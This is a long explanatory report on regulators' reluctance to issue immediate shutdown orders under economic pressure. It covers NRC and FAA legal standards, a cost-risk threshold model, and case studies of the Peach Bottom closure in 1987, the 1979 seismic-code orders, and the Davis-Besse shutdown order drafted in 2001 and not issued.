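# Regulators hesitating to use summary shutdown powers under economic pressure

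## Orders that stop an operation before a hearing, and why they are hard to issue

A summary shutdown order is a government order that stops an operation immediately, with any hearing held afterwards. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft. California has halted driverless cars, and in June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department took two AI models offline.

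Regulators have the power to stop an operation before a hearing because some hazards could cause harm before the hearing is over. A closed reactor sells no electricity and a grounded fleet carries no passengers, so the licensee (the company that holds the permit), its customers and its investors start losing money on the first day. Economic pressure means these expected losses, to the extent that they influence the regulator's decision. This pressure may lead regulators to stop dangerous operations later than they should.

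### The legal tests

An ordinary enforcement order lets the licensee keep operating while it contests the order. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule in the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, as of 9 July 2026, the agency serves an order alleging a violation or a potentially hazardous condition, and the licensee has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. The recipient can ordinarily contest the order before its terms take effect, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the notice that last clarified how such challenges work.

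The NRC may make an order take effect before a hearing if it finds that the public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful. It must state its reasons. The licensee can then ask a presiding officer to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to reply in writing, and the presiding officer generally rules within 15 days. The plant stays shut throughout because the presiding officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime, and even a ruling for the licensee has no effect until the commissioners act on it.

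In that dispute the licensee must bring evidence first, but the staff carry the burden of persuasion. They need "adequate evidence", which an NRC licensing board in 2005 took to mean reliable, probative and substantial "but not preponderant", so they can win without showing that their case is more likely right than not. The board asked for evidence of a violation and evidence that it was willful or posed a risk calling for immediate action. The rule is somewhat wider, since a hazardous condition can justify an order without any violation. The NRC recalls that when it added the fast challenge in 1992, it conceded that someone may lose a job under an immediate order before the case is over, but it gave health and safety more weight.

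The FAA's power is looser. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 46105. Regulations and orders*, an ordinary aviation safety order takes effect "within a reasonable time" and must include findings of fact. For an emergency order, the Administrator, who heads the agency, only has to be "of the opinion" that a safety emergency exists in air commerce and requires immediate action. The Administrator may then act with or without notice, and without following the procedures in that part of the statute or in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agency decisions. An older wording of the provision said the Administrator could act without an answer from the affected party, a hearing or the filing of a report. The Administrator must still open a proceeding about the emergency immediately.

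Neither test refers to money, but both use the word "may", so an official who is convinced of the danger can still decide not to issue the order. Economic pressure can influence that decision without appearing in the legal reasoning. The burden of proof might explain some hesitation at the NRC, but it explains very little at the FAA, where the Administrator's opinion is enough.

### Adequate protection

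When the NRC refers to "safety", it means adequate protection, the standard that the Atomic Energy Act sets for every reactor. Jamali (2015), a retired Energy Department adviser writing in *Nuclear News*, notes that the Act does not define the standard concretely and that the NRC and the courts have declined to do so, leaving the commission to judge each case. Officials do consult risk estimates, especially core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that an accident damages the reactor's fuel. The usual benchmark is one in 10,000, but the commission has not made it the legal limit because the estimates are too uncertain. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit stressed that adequate protection does not mean freedom from risk. An official considering a shutdown order therefore has no figure at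 which the plant must close, and a plant that complies with the NRC's requirements is presumed to be adequately safe.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator deciding whether to stop an operation can err by shutting down one that was safe enough to continue (a false alarm) or by failing to stop one that was too dangerous to continue (a missed hazard).

The FAA's grounding of the DC-10 airliner in 1979 may have been a false alarm. The agency grounded the plane after the crash of American Airlines flight 191 and lifted the order a month later, once investigators had traced the crash to a faulty maintenance procedure and cleared the design, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. Even this case is not clear-cut, because a faulty maintenance procedure can damage more than one aircraft, and during that month nobody could be sure whether maintenance or design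 was to blame.

A regulator can compare the risk of continued operation with the cost of a shutdown by expressing both in dollars. Let *p* be the probability that continued operation leads to an accident that a shutdown would prevent, *L* the harm from that accident, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Continued operation costs *p* × *L* on average, so a shutdown is worth it when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

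Suppose closing a reactor for repairs costs $50 million, and the accident that worries the staff would do $10 billion of harm. The threshold probability for closing the reactor is $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.5%. If the staff put the probability of the accident at 1%, the expected loss from keeping it running is $100 million, twice the cost of closing it, so they should close it.

If a regulator shut down 100 reactors that each had a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident, about 99 of them would have had no accident had they kept running, and their licensees could say afterwards that the orders prevented nothing. The orders would still be justified, because a reactor with that risk is not safe enough to run, but they would look like false alarms to outsiders.

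The threshold is also easy to confuse with the standard of proof. "Adequate evidence" describes how well the staff must support the facts behind their order, and does not require them to show that an accident is likely. A regulator who insists on proof that the plant is unsafe before acting has in effect raised the threshold from 0.5% to above 50%.

The formula has several weaknesses. It assigns a monetary value to deaths, and it treats a small chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, which many people would reject. *C* is also easy to overstate, because if the plant is due to close for refuelling anyway, only the extra cost of closing early should count. The biggest difficulty is usually estimating *p*. If honest estimates for the invented reactor run from 0.1% to 1%, the threshold falls within that range, and the formula can't determine whether a shutdown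 is justified.

### When waiting is worth it

Regulators can often let an operation run for a few more weeks until better information arrives, instead of choosing between stopping it now and never stopping it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the invented reactor has a defect. The accident can happen only if it does, and then the chance is 5%, spread evenly over the next 40 weeks. The overall *p* is still 1%. Suppose also that a test done while the plant runs will show in four weeks whether the reactor has the defect.

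| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop now | $50 million |
| Run for 40 weeks without the test | $100 million |
| Run for four weeks, then stop only if the test finds the defect | about $20 million |

The last figure has two parts. Running for four more weeks carries a 0.1% chance of the accident, an expected cost of $10 million, and there is then a 20% chance of having to pay the $50 million anyway. Even though *p* is double the threshold, waiting has a lower expected cost than stopping immediately, because there is an 80% chance that the test will show a shutdown is unnecessary.

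This argument for delay is reasonable only if the test result could change the decision and the danger during the wait is small, both of which a regulator can check. If the only decisive test requires a closed plant, keeping the plant running adds risk without producing information. In this example, stopping at once is cheaper if the chance of an accident during the four weeks is above 0.4%. A temporary closure may be better still. If closing the plant for just those four weeks cost $5 million and avoided $10 million of risk, the regulator should close it, test it and reopen it if the result is good.

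Regulators who wait once also tend to wait again. If the result keeps being delayed and a regulator grants ten four-week extensions, each carrying a tenth of the 1% risk, the regulator has accepted the whole risk without ever deciding to.

### The regulator's own threshold

Officials personally bear only part of *C* and *L*, through criticism, litigation and damaged careers, and their share of one may be larger than their share of the other.

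An unnecessary shutdown order causes immediate, visible losses for a licensee that is organised and has lawyers, engineers and access to politicians. A correct order prevents an accident, but nobody can point to an accident that did not happen, and the people it would have killed do not know they were saved. Section 2.202 gives the licensee a quick way to contest an order, but contains no matching procedure for a neighbour of the plant who thinks the staff should have issued one.

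Suppose an official counts *C* in full but, for these reasons, gives the avoided accident only a quarter of the weight it should have. The risk at which the official would shut down the hypothetical reactor then rises from 0.5% to 2%, so the reactor keeps running at a 1% risk. This can happen even if the official is not corrupt and is unaware of the bias.

Officials also have an incentive to order shutdowns, because after a disaster investigators and the press ask who knew and who could have stopped it. An official who fears that inquiry more than the licensee's anger may set the threshold below *C*/*L* and stop operations that ought to continue. Which fear is stronger probably depends a good deal on whether people have already died. The Regulatory Review recounts that two earlier crashes had made the public doubt the DC-10 before the FAA grounded it, and the agency's 2019 order against the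 Boeing 737 MAX also followed two crashes. Before a first accident, outsiders can see the cost of stopping, but the evidence of danger is only in technical documents.

### Weighing cost and yielding to pressure

A regulator that considers cost has not necessarily yielded to economic pressure, because the law sometimes allows it to do so. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the NRC may not consider economic cost when it decides what adequate protection requires for reactors, or when it enforces that standard against a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The NRC may consider cost when deciding whether to require safety beyond that level. The court relied partly on a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that a plant is "no safer because it is needed".

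The case concerned backfits, which are changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders at plants it has already licensed. The judges struck down a rule that let the NRC consider cost when defining adequate protection. The NRC issued a corrected rule in 1988, which survived its own court challenge, according to the agency's backfitting guidelines. Under the July 2026 text of *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the eCFR, an extra safety measure must bring a substantial gain that justifies its cost, including the cost of downtime. A measure necessary for adequate protection is compulsory whatever it costs. If the NRC must act immediately, it can document its evaluation afterwards, so missing paperwork is a poor reason for delay. These rules may change, as the NRC proposed revisions on 1 July 2026 to the parts of its regulations that contain both this rule and the one on orders, Power Magazine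 reported.

So *C*/*L* is a way to judge decisions and does not state nuclear law. Once a reactor falls below adequate protection, a larger *C* does not change the legal threshold. Judge Stephen Williams, concurring in the 1987 case, thought the majority had gone further than it needed to. He argued that if energy were very scarce, the economic damage from losing nuclear power could kill more people than a costly safety measure would save, and a regulator that ignored cost would then endanger health. He also called that scenario remote, and the loss of one plant's revenue is far less severe.

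The law allows cost to be considered in one other case, when two methods both achieve adequate protection. The licensee can ordinarily choose between them, and the NRC may consider cost if it has to prescribe one. That provision covers modifications, but a licensee facing a shutdown can make a similar argument by offering compensatory measures, which are temporary precautions taken in return for permission to keep running. The question is then whether the precautions make the plant safe enough, not what a shutdown would cost. Because adequate protection has no numerical definition, an official who would like to avoid a shutdown has latitude to accept them. The FAA's emergency provision does not mention cost, so the limit on considering it is less clear in aviation.

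Evidence that officials discussed money is not enough to show whether they weighed cost lawfully or yielded to economic pressure. Lawful weighing should leave a record of a cost estimate made before the decision and used for a purpose the law allows, with risk estimated separately. Yielding is more likely where the file hardly mentions cost but the safety judgment repeatedly shifts in the licensee's favor. Staff might demand stronger proof than "adequate evidence", accept a lower risk figure without new data, or set a deadline that matches the company's schedule but has no engineering basis. Testimony and internal messages can help, though people rarely write down that they yielded.

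The best evidence that cost influences shutdown decisions would come from two plants with the same risk and very different shutdown costs. If the regulator closed the one that was cheaper to shut down and left the other running, cost would be the likely explanation. Such pairs are rare. More often there is only a single decision to study, such as the shutdown order that NRC staff drafted for the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001 but never issued. In these cases, it is useful to ask what information the regulator was waiting for, whether it could have changed the decision, and how quickly the regulator acted once it arrived.

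## Peach Bottom, 1987: a reactor ordered shut seven days after a tip

In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It spent seven days checking the tip before deciding whether to close the plant. The licensee, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had two working reactors there, but Unit 2 was already down for refuelling, so an order would stop only Unit 3 from producing power.

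### From the tip to the order

The tip came by telephone on Tuesday 24 March. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers late in 1986 to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, and when nothing improved they went to the NRC. This account comes from a January 1988 letter by Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities fund to evaluate their plants. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

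Region I, the NRC office responsible for the plant, assigned inspectors to watch the control room around the clock until it could corroborate the story. According to a staff briefing for Pennsylvania officials filed with Gallo's *Enforcement History* (1987), its investigators had heard by 26 March that staff at every level on shift were involved and that management knew. On Friday 27 March J. W. Gallagher, the company's vice president for nuclear operations, wrote to the plant's managers that the allegation had arrived only the day before, without names or times. He ordered them to suspend anyone who appeared to be asleep and to recommend dismissal.

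The investigators kept interviewing through the weekend. In a memo of thanks titled *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom* (1987), Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, credited those interviews with showing an immediate safety concern and making the order possible. An NRC official delivered the order by hand at 11:30 a.m. on Tuesday 31 March. It gave the company 36 hours to bring Unit 3 to cold shutdown, in which the reactor is off and its water has cooled below boiling point. Operators began at 11:40 and finished by midnight.

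The week's delay was easy to justify because interviews could settle whether the tip was true without closing the plant, and inspectors in the control room reduced the danger in the meantime. But the inspectors could not have kept up that watch for long. Plant staff later alleged that one of them had fallen asleep on the night of 29 March. An internal NRC investigation did not substantiate this, but concluded that the inspector had become very tired and had left the room to recover.

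### The findings and the reasoning

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) summarised the order for other plants. It reported that control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers at each level had either known and condoned this or should have known and stopped it.

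The staff briefing described one occasion when all three operators were asleep while the shift supervisor read a magazine. On another, the shift superintendent, the supervisor and two operators slept while the third operator was in a different room. One superintendent slept for an hour and a half. The staff gave four reasons for their decision, none of which concerned cost or the supply of electricity: the sleeping was pervasive, it was long-standing, several witnesses had corroborated it, and management had known about it and failed to correct it.

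*Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes Stello's reasoning from the order. Stello wrote that the company "knew or should have known" that its operations staff were unwilling or unable to comply with NRC requirements, and that it had not managed to correct the problem. He concluded that the NRC lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

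That argument infers an immediate threat from a lack of assurance, without estimating the chance of an accident. A sleeping operator alone does not cause a meltdown, since a reactor has automatic safety systems, and the order did not estimate the frequency of core damage at a plant whose night shift might not respond to an alarm. In effect, Stello required the company to show that it could run the plant safely, rather than requiring the NRC staff to show that an accident was likely. The legal test for immediate orders allowed this.

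Philadelphia Electric's managers saw the problem differently. James Everett, the chief executive, told employees on 3 April that the problem was some people's attitude, not the plant's condition or the staff's technical skill. The operations superintendent wrote four days later that the basic problem was "the NRC's perception" of a casual attitude to safety. Later evidence favoured the NRC. In May the company told an industry panel that its own inquiry had produced allegations of sleeping or inattention against essentially every control room operator. INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in September and gave the plant its lowest rating.

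### The warnings before the tip

INPO had told the company in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later Pate wrote to Everett that standards there were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, a 5. It raised the rating to 4 after a visit in October 1986. The NRC later concluded that operators were sleeping on shift by the end of that month.

The NRC had itself recorded years of trouble at the plant. Gallo, the NRC branch chief who covered it, listed 29 letters, conferences, fines and other enforcement steps between April 1981 and February 1987. The six fines on the list totaled $485,000. The largest, $200,000 in June 1986, followed a start-up in which operators withdrew control rods, which regulate the reactor's power, in the wrong sequence. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability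 Office, also put the penalties at $485,000 and counted eight notices of violation between 1970 and 1987. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) placed Peach Bottom in a lower range of performance ratings than 15 other plants.

These fines were small compared with the cost of shutting down the reactor. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulates the state's electricity rates, calculated that replacement power cost $5.85 million in April 1987. The company disputed the figure, but if it is roughly right, all the fines together equalled the cost of about two and a half days of replacement power.

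One night in June 1985, an NRC inspector found the Unit 3 operator apparently asleep at the control panel, with eyes closed and head tilted back. The operator claimed to have been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. The NRC held a conference with the company but took no enforcement action. Thomas Murley, who headed the NRC's reactor office, described the incident to Maryland's congressional delegation in February 1988, in testimony filed with Gutierrez's *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987).

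The company responded to criticism with an improvement programme in 1985. By 1986 the plant had the attention of the NRC's most senior officials. An assessment that June found no evidence that management was improving operations, and Stello wrote to Everett about it. After a meeting with Stello in August, the company introduced a larger "enhancement" programme. In early November the NRC's chairman and Stello met Everett privately in Atlanta. Operators had been sleeping on shift for months when the NRC attended a progress meeting on the enhancement programme at the plant on 20 February 1987.

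The NRC had resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, but it learned about the sleeping operators from the General Electric engineers. By February 1988 Peach Bottom had three residents, while most sites with two reactors had two. More inspectors might not have helped, because operators can sit up when an inspector walks in. The engineers worked the night shifts with them and saw what happened when no inspector was there. GAO reported that after the shutdown the NRC allowed inspections without advance notice to the utility.

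### Whether the order was quick or late

The NRC acted quickly once it had evidence of widespread sleeping. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) criticised the agency for not ordering a shutdown almost two years earlier, when it had a similar concern. But before March 1987 the NRC had seen only one operator with closed eyes, who might have been asleep. That disputed incident was a weak basis for closing a plant, and much weaker evidence than a whole shift asleep.

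The order came late as a response to the company's management problems. Stello's reasoning depended on the company's enforcement history and its failure to correct its staff, and the NRC had most of that evidence by the summer of 1986. Each new improvement programme gave the agency a reason to wait for results. The tip added proof that the programmes were not working, and nobody could dismiss it as a dispute about paperwork.

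Economic pressure may have contributed to those earlier delays, but GAO's 1987 report offers another explanation. The NRC had no guidelines on when to close a plant, and its commissioners did not agree on what counted as an undue risk. At a congressional hearing in May 1986, Commissioner James Asselstine said the agency should have closed another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, before a series of equipment failures there in June 1985. Commissioner Lando Zech knew of no incident at any plant in 1985 that amounted to undue risk. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, saw no undue risk because plants had equipment, trained staff and procedures to deal with incidents.

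GAO also examined five other plants with long records of safety problems, none of which the NRC had ordered to close. At four of them, an incident forced a shutdown or the utility stopped the plant itself. An NRC official told GAO that when the agency finds a serious violation, it talks to the utility first and orders it to justify continued operation only if the talks fail. That practice can explain years of delay even if no official considered money. Economic pressure could also have contributed, since a vague standard for ordering shutdowns leaves officials room to give way to cost.

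The NRC responded more slowly to a similar tip in 2007. In March of that year it heard that security guards at Peach Bottom were napping in the room where they wait to respond to intruders. It wrote to the owner a month later, and the owner replied that the guards were attentive. NRC inspectors also found them attentive in August. In September a New York television station broadcast videos of sleeping guards, and the NRC eventually issued a mild sanction without a fine. Lochbaum sees this as the same misconduct treated in opposite ways. The lighter penalty may be justified, because a guard in a waiting room is less critical to safety than an operator at the controls. But that difference does not explain why the NRC began by asking the owner in 2007, when in 1987 it had sent its own people into the control room within a day.

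### What the closure cost

Nobody knew on 31 March how long the plant would stay shut, but Everett guessed months. Unit 2 restarted on 22 May 1989. Unit 3, the reactor that the order had actually stopped, stayed closed until 11 December 1989, more than two years and eight months after the order.

By the spring of 1989 the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Some of that spending would have happened without the order, because Philadelphia Electric had already planned to close Unit 3 to replace pipes and did that work during the shutdown. The NRC could not have weighed the full amount in March 1987, when the visible cost was the lost output of one reactor for an unknown number of months.

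Customers were partly protected. Pennsylvania law barred the company from charging them for replacement power if imprudent management had caused the outage, and the company said it would not try to recover costs caused solely by the NRC's order. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that in February 1988 the state commission also ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant was allowed to restart. Shareholders therefore bore much of the loss, and customers had less reason than usual to press for an early reopening. The plant's other owners sued Philadelphia Electric in July 1988.

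In August 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history but only about 0.5% of what the shutdown cost the company. The agency also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first civil penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. Pate had warned in January that the operators would see themselves as scapegoats because nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. Austin resigned as president in February, and Everett retired in April.

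### Reopening without criteria

The order barred the company from restarting the plant until Region I approved a detailed plan for running it safely. The company submitted its first plan in August 1987. The NRC objected that the plan did not clearly connect its remedies to the causes of the problem and did not admit that corporate management had failed. The company revised the corporate part in November and the whole plan in April 1988. It replaced the plant's entire chain of operations managers and retrained the operators who stayed. According to a note filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), NRC inspectors and company managers told a visiting commissioner in March 1989 that the company was trying to replace a "generate power" philosophy with a culture of safety and reliability.

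When the NRC announced the fines, Joseph Rhodes of the Pennsylvania utility commission speculated that they might have cleared the way for a quick restart. Later events do not fit this well. Zech, by then the NRC's chairman, told the company in September 1988 that he was nowhere near ready to authorise a restart, and the plant stayed shut for another eight months. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3-0 to lift the order, with one commissioner abroad and another abstaining because of a past seat on Philadelphia Electric's board.

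GAO judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but found that the agency had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. Without such criteria, an official deciding whether to order a shutdown cannot estimate how long the plant will be closed, and the utility can plausibly predict a very long and expensive closure. GAO recommended that the criteria include approval of the utility's plan, inspections, an independent review and public participation. The NRC adopted restart guidelines containing all four in March 1990.

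### Earlier shutdown orders

On 13 March 1979 the NRC issued immediate shutdown orders covering five reactors: Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia, Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by Three Mile Island Alert, is therefore wrong to call the 1987 order "the first and only occasion" on which the NRC had ordered a nuclear plant to shut down.

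The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a faulty computer code to calculate how much an earthquake would strain the reactors' pipes. An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically, and the code added the two loads with their plus and minus signs, so they could cancel out. If the horizontal shaking put a load of +10 on a pipe support and the vertical shaking put a load of −8 on it, the code would give a total of 2. But shaking reverses direction, so the loads can also reinforce each other. Adding their sizes gives 18, and the usual method, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 12.8. A support that looked safe under a load of 2 might fail under a load of 12.8 or 18.

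The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acted even faster than it later would at Peach Bottom. Beaver Valley's licensee explained the error to NRC staff on 8 March and voluntarily shut the reactor down the next day. Staff then spent three days checking designs at Stone & Webster's offices, where they found several pipe stresses above the allowable limit. Five days after the 8 March meeting, the NRC ordered Surry 1's licensee to shut the reactor down within 48 hours. Surry 2 was already shut down for repairs.

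The case for letting the plants run was that engineers could redo the calculations without closing a reactor, and a severe earthquake in any particular few weeks was unlikely. According to a staff memo, more than 200 computer runs had to be repeated, and the plants could restart between the end of April and early June at best. Someone wrote to the NRC on 23 March 1979 proposing alternatives to the shutdown, and the agency replied that none of them would have dealt adequately with the problem. The orders might have been false alarms under a strict comparison of costs and risks, but the NRC's rules required safety systems to withstand earthquakes, and the agency could no longer show that these systems would. According to GAO, the NRC later found similar earthquake concerns at other plants but did not order them to close.

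In 1983 the commissioners ordered another five reactors to shut within 30 days so that inspectors could look for cracks in their cooling pipes, as the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. According to *N-reactors must close*, an anonymous source told the news agency NZPA that the operators had refused repeated requests to stop voluntarily. Unlike in the 1979 and 1983 cases, the NRC closed Peach Bottom because of how its staff behaved, not because it suspected a defect in the pipes.

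## Davis-Besse, 2001: a shutdown order drafted and not issued

In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year because they believed that metal tubes in its lid had probably cracked. They never issued the order. The licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, kept the reactor running until 16 February 2002. Less than three weeks later, its workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid. The NRC's inspector general blamed the delay largely on a wish to save FirstEnergy money, but the agency's commissioners rejected that account.

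### How a reactor's lid can fail

The fuel at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of water, which carries away the heat. The water is at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, and a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch keeps it from boiling. The vessel's lid, called the reactor vessel head, is an 80-ton steel dome that workers unbolt when they replace the fuel.

In 2001 the reactor head had 69 nozzles, metal tubes about four inches across that passed through it. The machinery that moved the control rods sat on top of the nozzles. A weld at the inner surface of the head held each nozzle in place.

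Nozzles can crack after years of stress in hot water. A crack that runs along a nozzle lets water leak out but leaves the tube in one piece. A crack that runs around it above the weld is more dangerous, because once it goes all the way around and through the wall, nothing holds the upper part down. Water at 2,000 pounds per square inch, acting on the roughly 12.6 square inches of a four-inch circle, would push on that part with a force of up to about 25,000 pounds. Engineers expected a broken nozzle to shoot out of the head, according to the Justice Department's *FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Reactor water would then escape through the hole, and if the emergency systems failed to replace it, the fuel could melt.

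Leaking water can also damage the head itself. The water contains boric acid, which helps operators control the reaction but corrodes carbon steel. A thin stainless steel lining protects the inside of the head, but the outside is bare. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. If the acid stays wet, however, it becomes concentrated and can corrode steel quickly. A May 2004 GAO report on Davis-Besse cites an industry study that found corrosion rates of up to four inches a year.

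The NRC had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979. But in 2001 its staff were worried about cracks that might eject a nozzle, and corrosion of the head played no part in their decision.

### A deadline chosen for convenience

The most detailed account of that decision is the inspector general's report of 30 December 2002. A copy is filed with Arora's *Davis-Besse* (2013), an engineer's later message to the commissioners. The report begins with the discovery of cracked nozzles at four reactors between November 2000 and April 2001. At two of the reactors, both at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, operators found cracks running around the nozzles.

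On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the licensees of all 69 American reactors of this general type. Twelve of the reactors already had cracks or seemed highly likely to develop them. The bulletin asked their licensees to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why the reactors would keep meeting the NRC's requirements until a later inspection. A reactor had to be shut down for the inspection.

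The year-end deadline had no scientific basis. Staff told the inspector general that they chose it because it gave licensees five months to use a planned outage or arrange an extra one, and because there were too few trained people and machines to inspect all 12 reactors at once. They also wanted to avoid placing an undue financial burden on licensees. Cost had therefore influenced the timetable before anyone at the NRC was arguing about Davis-Besse.

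By 1 November the licensees of ten reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so in time. The NRC gave another, D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan, 19 extra days because it had already been shut for part of the year. That left only Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy wanted to wait for the refuelling outage on 30 March 2002. The company based its case largely on its inspections of the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000. It also warned senior NRC officials about the cost of an additional outage, the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio and the extra radiation inspectors would receive.

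The staff did not accept the old inspections as evidence. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002), a critique by two nuclear watchdog groups based on internal NRC records, reports that the three inspections had covered 94%, 72% and 65% of the nozzles. Boric acid had hidden the rest. The other six Babcock & Wilcox reactors all had cracked and leaking nozzles, and at three of them some cracks ran around the nozzle. Davis-Besse was the only one of the seven that nobody had properly inspected. Its licence allowed no leakage from the nozzles, but after a public meeting on 8 November a FirstEnergy vice president, Guy Campbell, agreed with an NRC analyst that nozzles at the plant were leaking, according to Gunter and Lochbaum.

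### From the draft order to the compromise

NRC managers decided on 31 October that a shutdown order should take effect on 31 December rather than immediately. Even Burkhart (2001), the staff member drafting it, was unsure whether they meant to use it, and told colleagues on 2 November in *Davis-Besse Order* about not knowing "what the status is regarding our intentions".

Samuel Collins, who headed the NRC's reactor office, sent the draft order on 16 November to William Travers, the executive director for operations. Collins wrote that without the inspections "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured", and called it "unacceptable" to run the reactor past 31 December without them. Stello had used much the same reasoning to close Peach Bottom. The NRC's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November Travers sent the draft to the commissioners and told them that the staff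 would wait at least five business days before issuing it. Because of a holiday, that meant 29 November at the earliest.

The commissioners' assistants asked why a reactor that could run safely on 31 December could not do so on 5 January. The staff struggled to answer because they had chosen the date for practical reasons. They could have replied that the risk grew with every week of operation, that licensees had already had five months, and that a deadline was still justified even though any date would be somewhat arbitrary.

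By mid-November the NRC had inspection results from six of the 12 high-risk reactors. Four had small cracks running around nozzles, but the staff judged that none posed an immediate danger. These results were a sensible reason to think an ejection at Davis-Besse before the spring was unlikely. But the staff already had most of this information when Travers sent the order to the commissioners, so it does not explain why they changed course the following week.

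On 27 November, a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president on Collins's instructions. The manager said the commissioners had the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list of compensatory measures that afternoon and presented them at a public meeting the next day, along with a revised risk analysis.

Between 12 and 16 NRC employees then met privately for several hours and voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order. Three voted for the order. The associate director who had called the meeting then asked them instead whether they expected a nozzle ejection or another serious event before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern prevented the reactor from running until then. Collins spoke to the three dissenters on 29 November. They said they did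 not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and Collins dropped the order. The NRC formally accepted FirstEnergy's offer on 4 December.

The second question was easier to agree on because even an unlikely accident can justify a shutdown. The second vote also left open whether the NRC now had the assurance that Collins had said was missing. On 30 November the staff told the commissioners' assistants that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles in the guidance the staff had used. The only principle they were confident it met was that the risk of core damage should rise only slightly.

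### What FirstEnergy offered

FirstEnergy's largest concession was to close the reactor on 16 February, six weeks earlier than the 30 March date it had planned. It told the NRC that it could not start refuelling sooner because the new fuel would not have arrived. The closing date was therefore based on the fuel delivery rather than on any calculation of how long the nozzles would last. FirstEnergy also promised to inspect every nozzle, which the NRC had been asking for since August.

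The company agreed to lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, because cracks grow more slowly in cooler metal. It claimed that this would slow their growth by 16%. Richard Barrett, an NRC manager, compared the options in an email that Gunter and Lochbaum quote, counting one month of growth at the old temperature as one unit:

| Plan | Crack growth from the start of December |
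|---|---|
| Close on 31 December, as in the draft order | 1 unit |
| Close on 16 February at the lower temperature | 2.5 months × 0.84 = 2.1 units |
| Close at the end of March, as FirstEnergy first proposed | 4 units |

Barrett called the February plan "a pretty good compromise". It allowed about half as much crack growth as FirstEnergy's first proposal, but twice as much as the order would have. Shutting down earlier reduced growth by 1.5 units, and the cooler water by only 0.4. Another staff calculation measured cracks in degrees around the nozzle, where 360 degrees is a complete break. The lower temperature would prevent less than two degrees of growth over two months, while the cracks at Oconee had reached about 165 degrees. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing".

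Two other measures were meant to help the plant cope with an accident. FirstEnergy would put off maintenance and testing of its backup safety systems so that they would be available if needed, and it would assign a "dedicated operator" to switch the emergency pumps from one water source to another. If a nozzle came out, the pumps would first draw water from an outdoor tank. Before the tank emptied, the operator would have to switch them by hand to reuse the water that had collected at the bottom of the containment building. In the plant's own studies, failure of this step accounted for 80% of the risk of core damage.

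NRC staff thought FirstEnergy was offering someone with no other duties, and GAO reports that they considered this the measure with a significant effect on the risk. On 7 December, three days after the NRC accepted the deal, its inspectors at the plant learned that the company would only brief one unlicensed operator each day, who would still do rounds and other work. Gareth Parry, an NRC risk analyst, pointed out that the whole control room crew concentrates on the switch anyway, so this person could add at most "another pair of eyes". The staff let the arrangement stand because they thought a briefing and a checklist would reduce mistakes.

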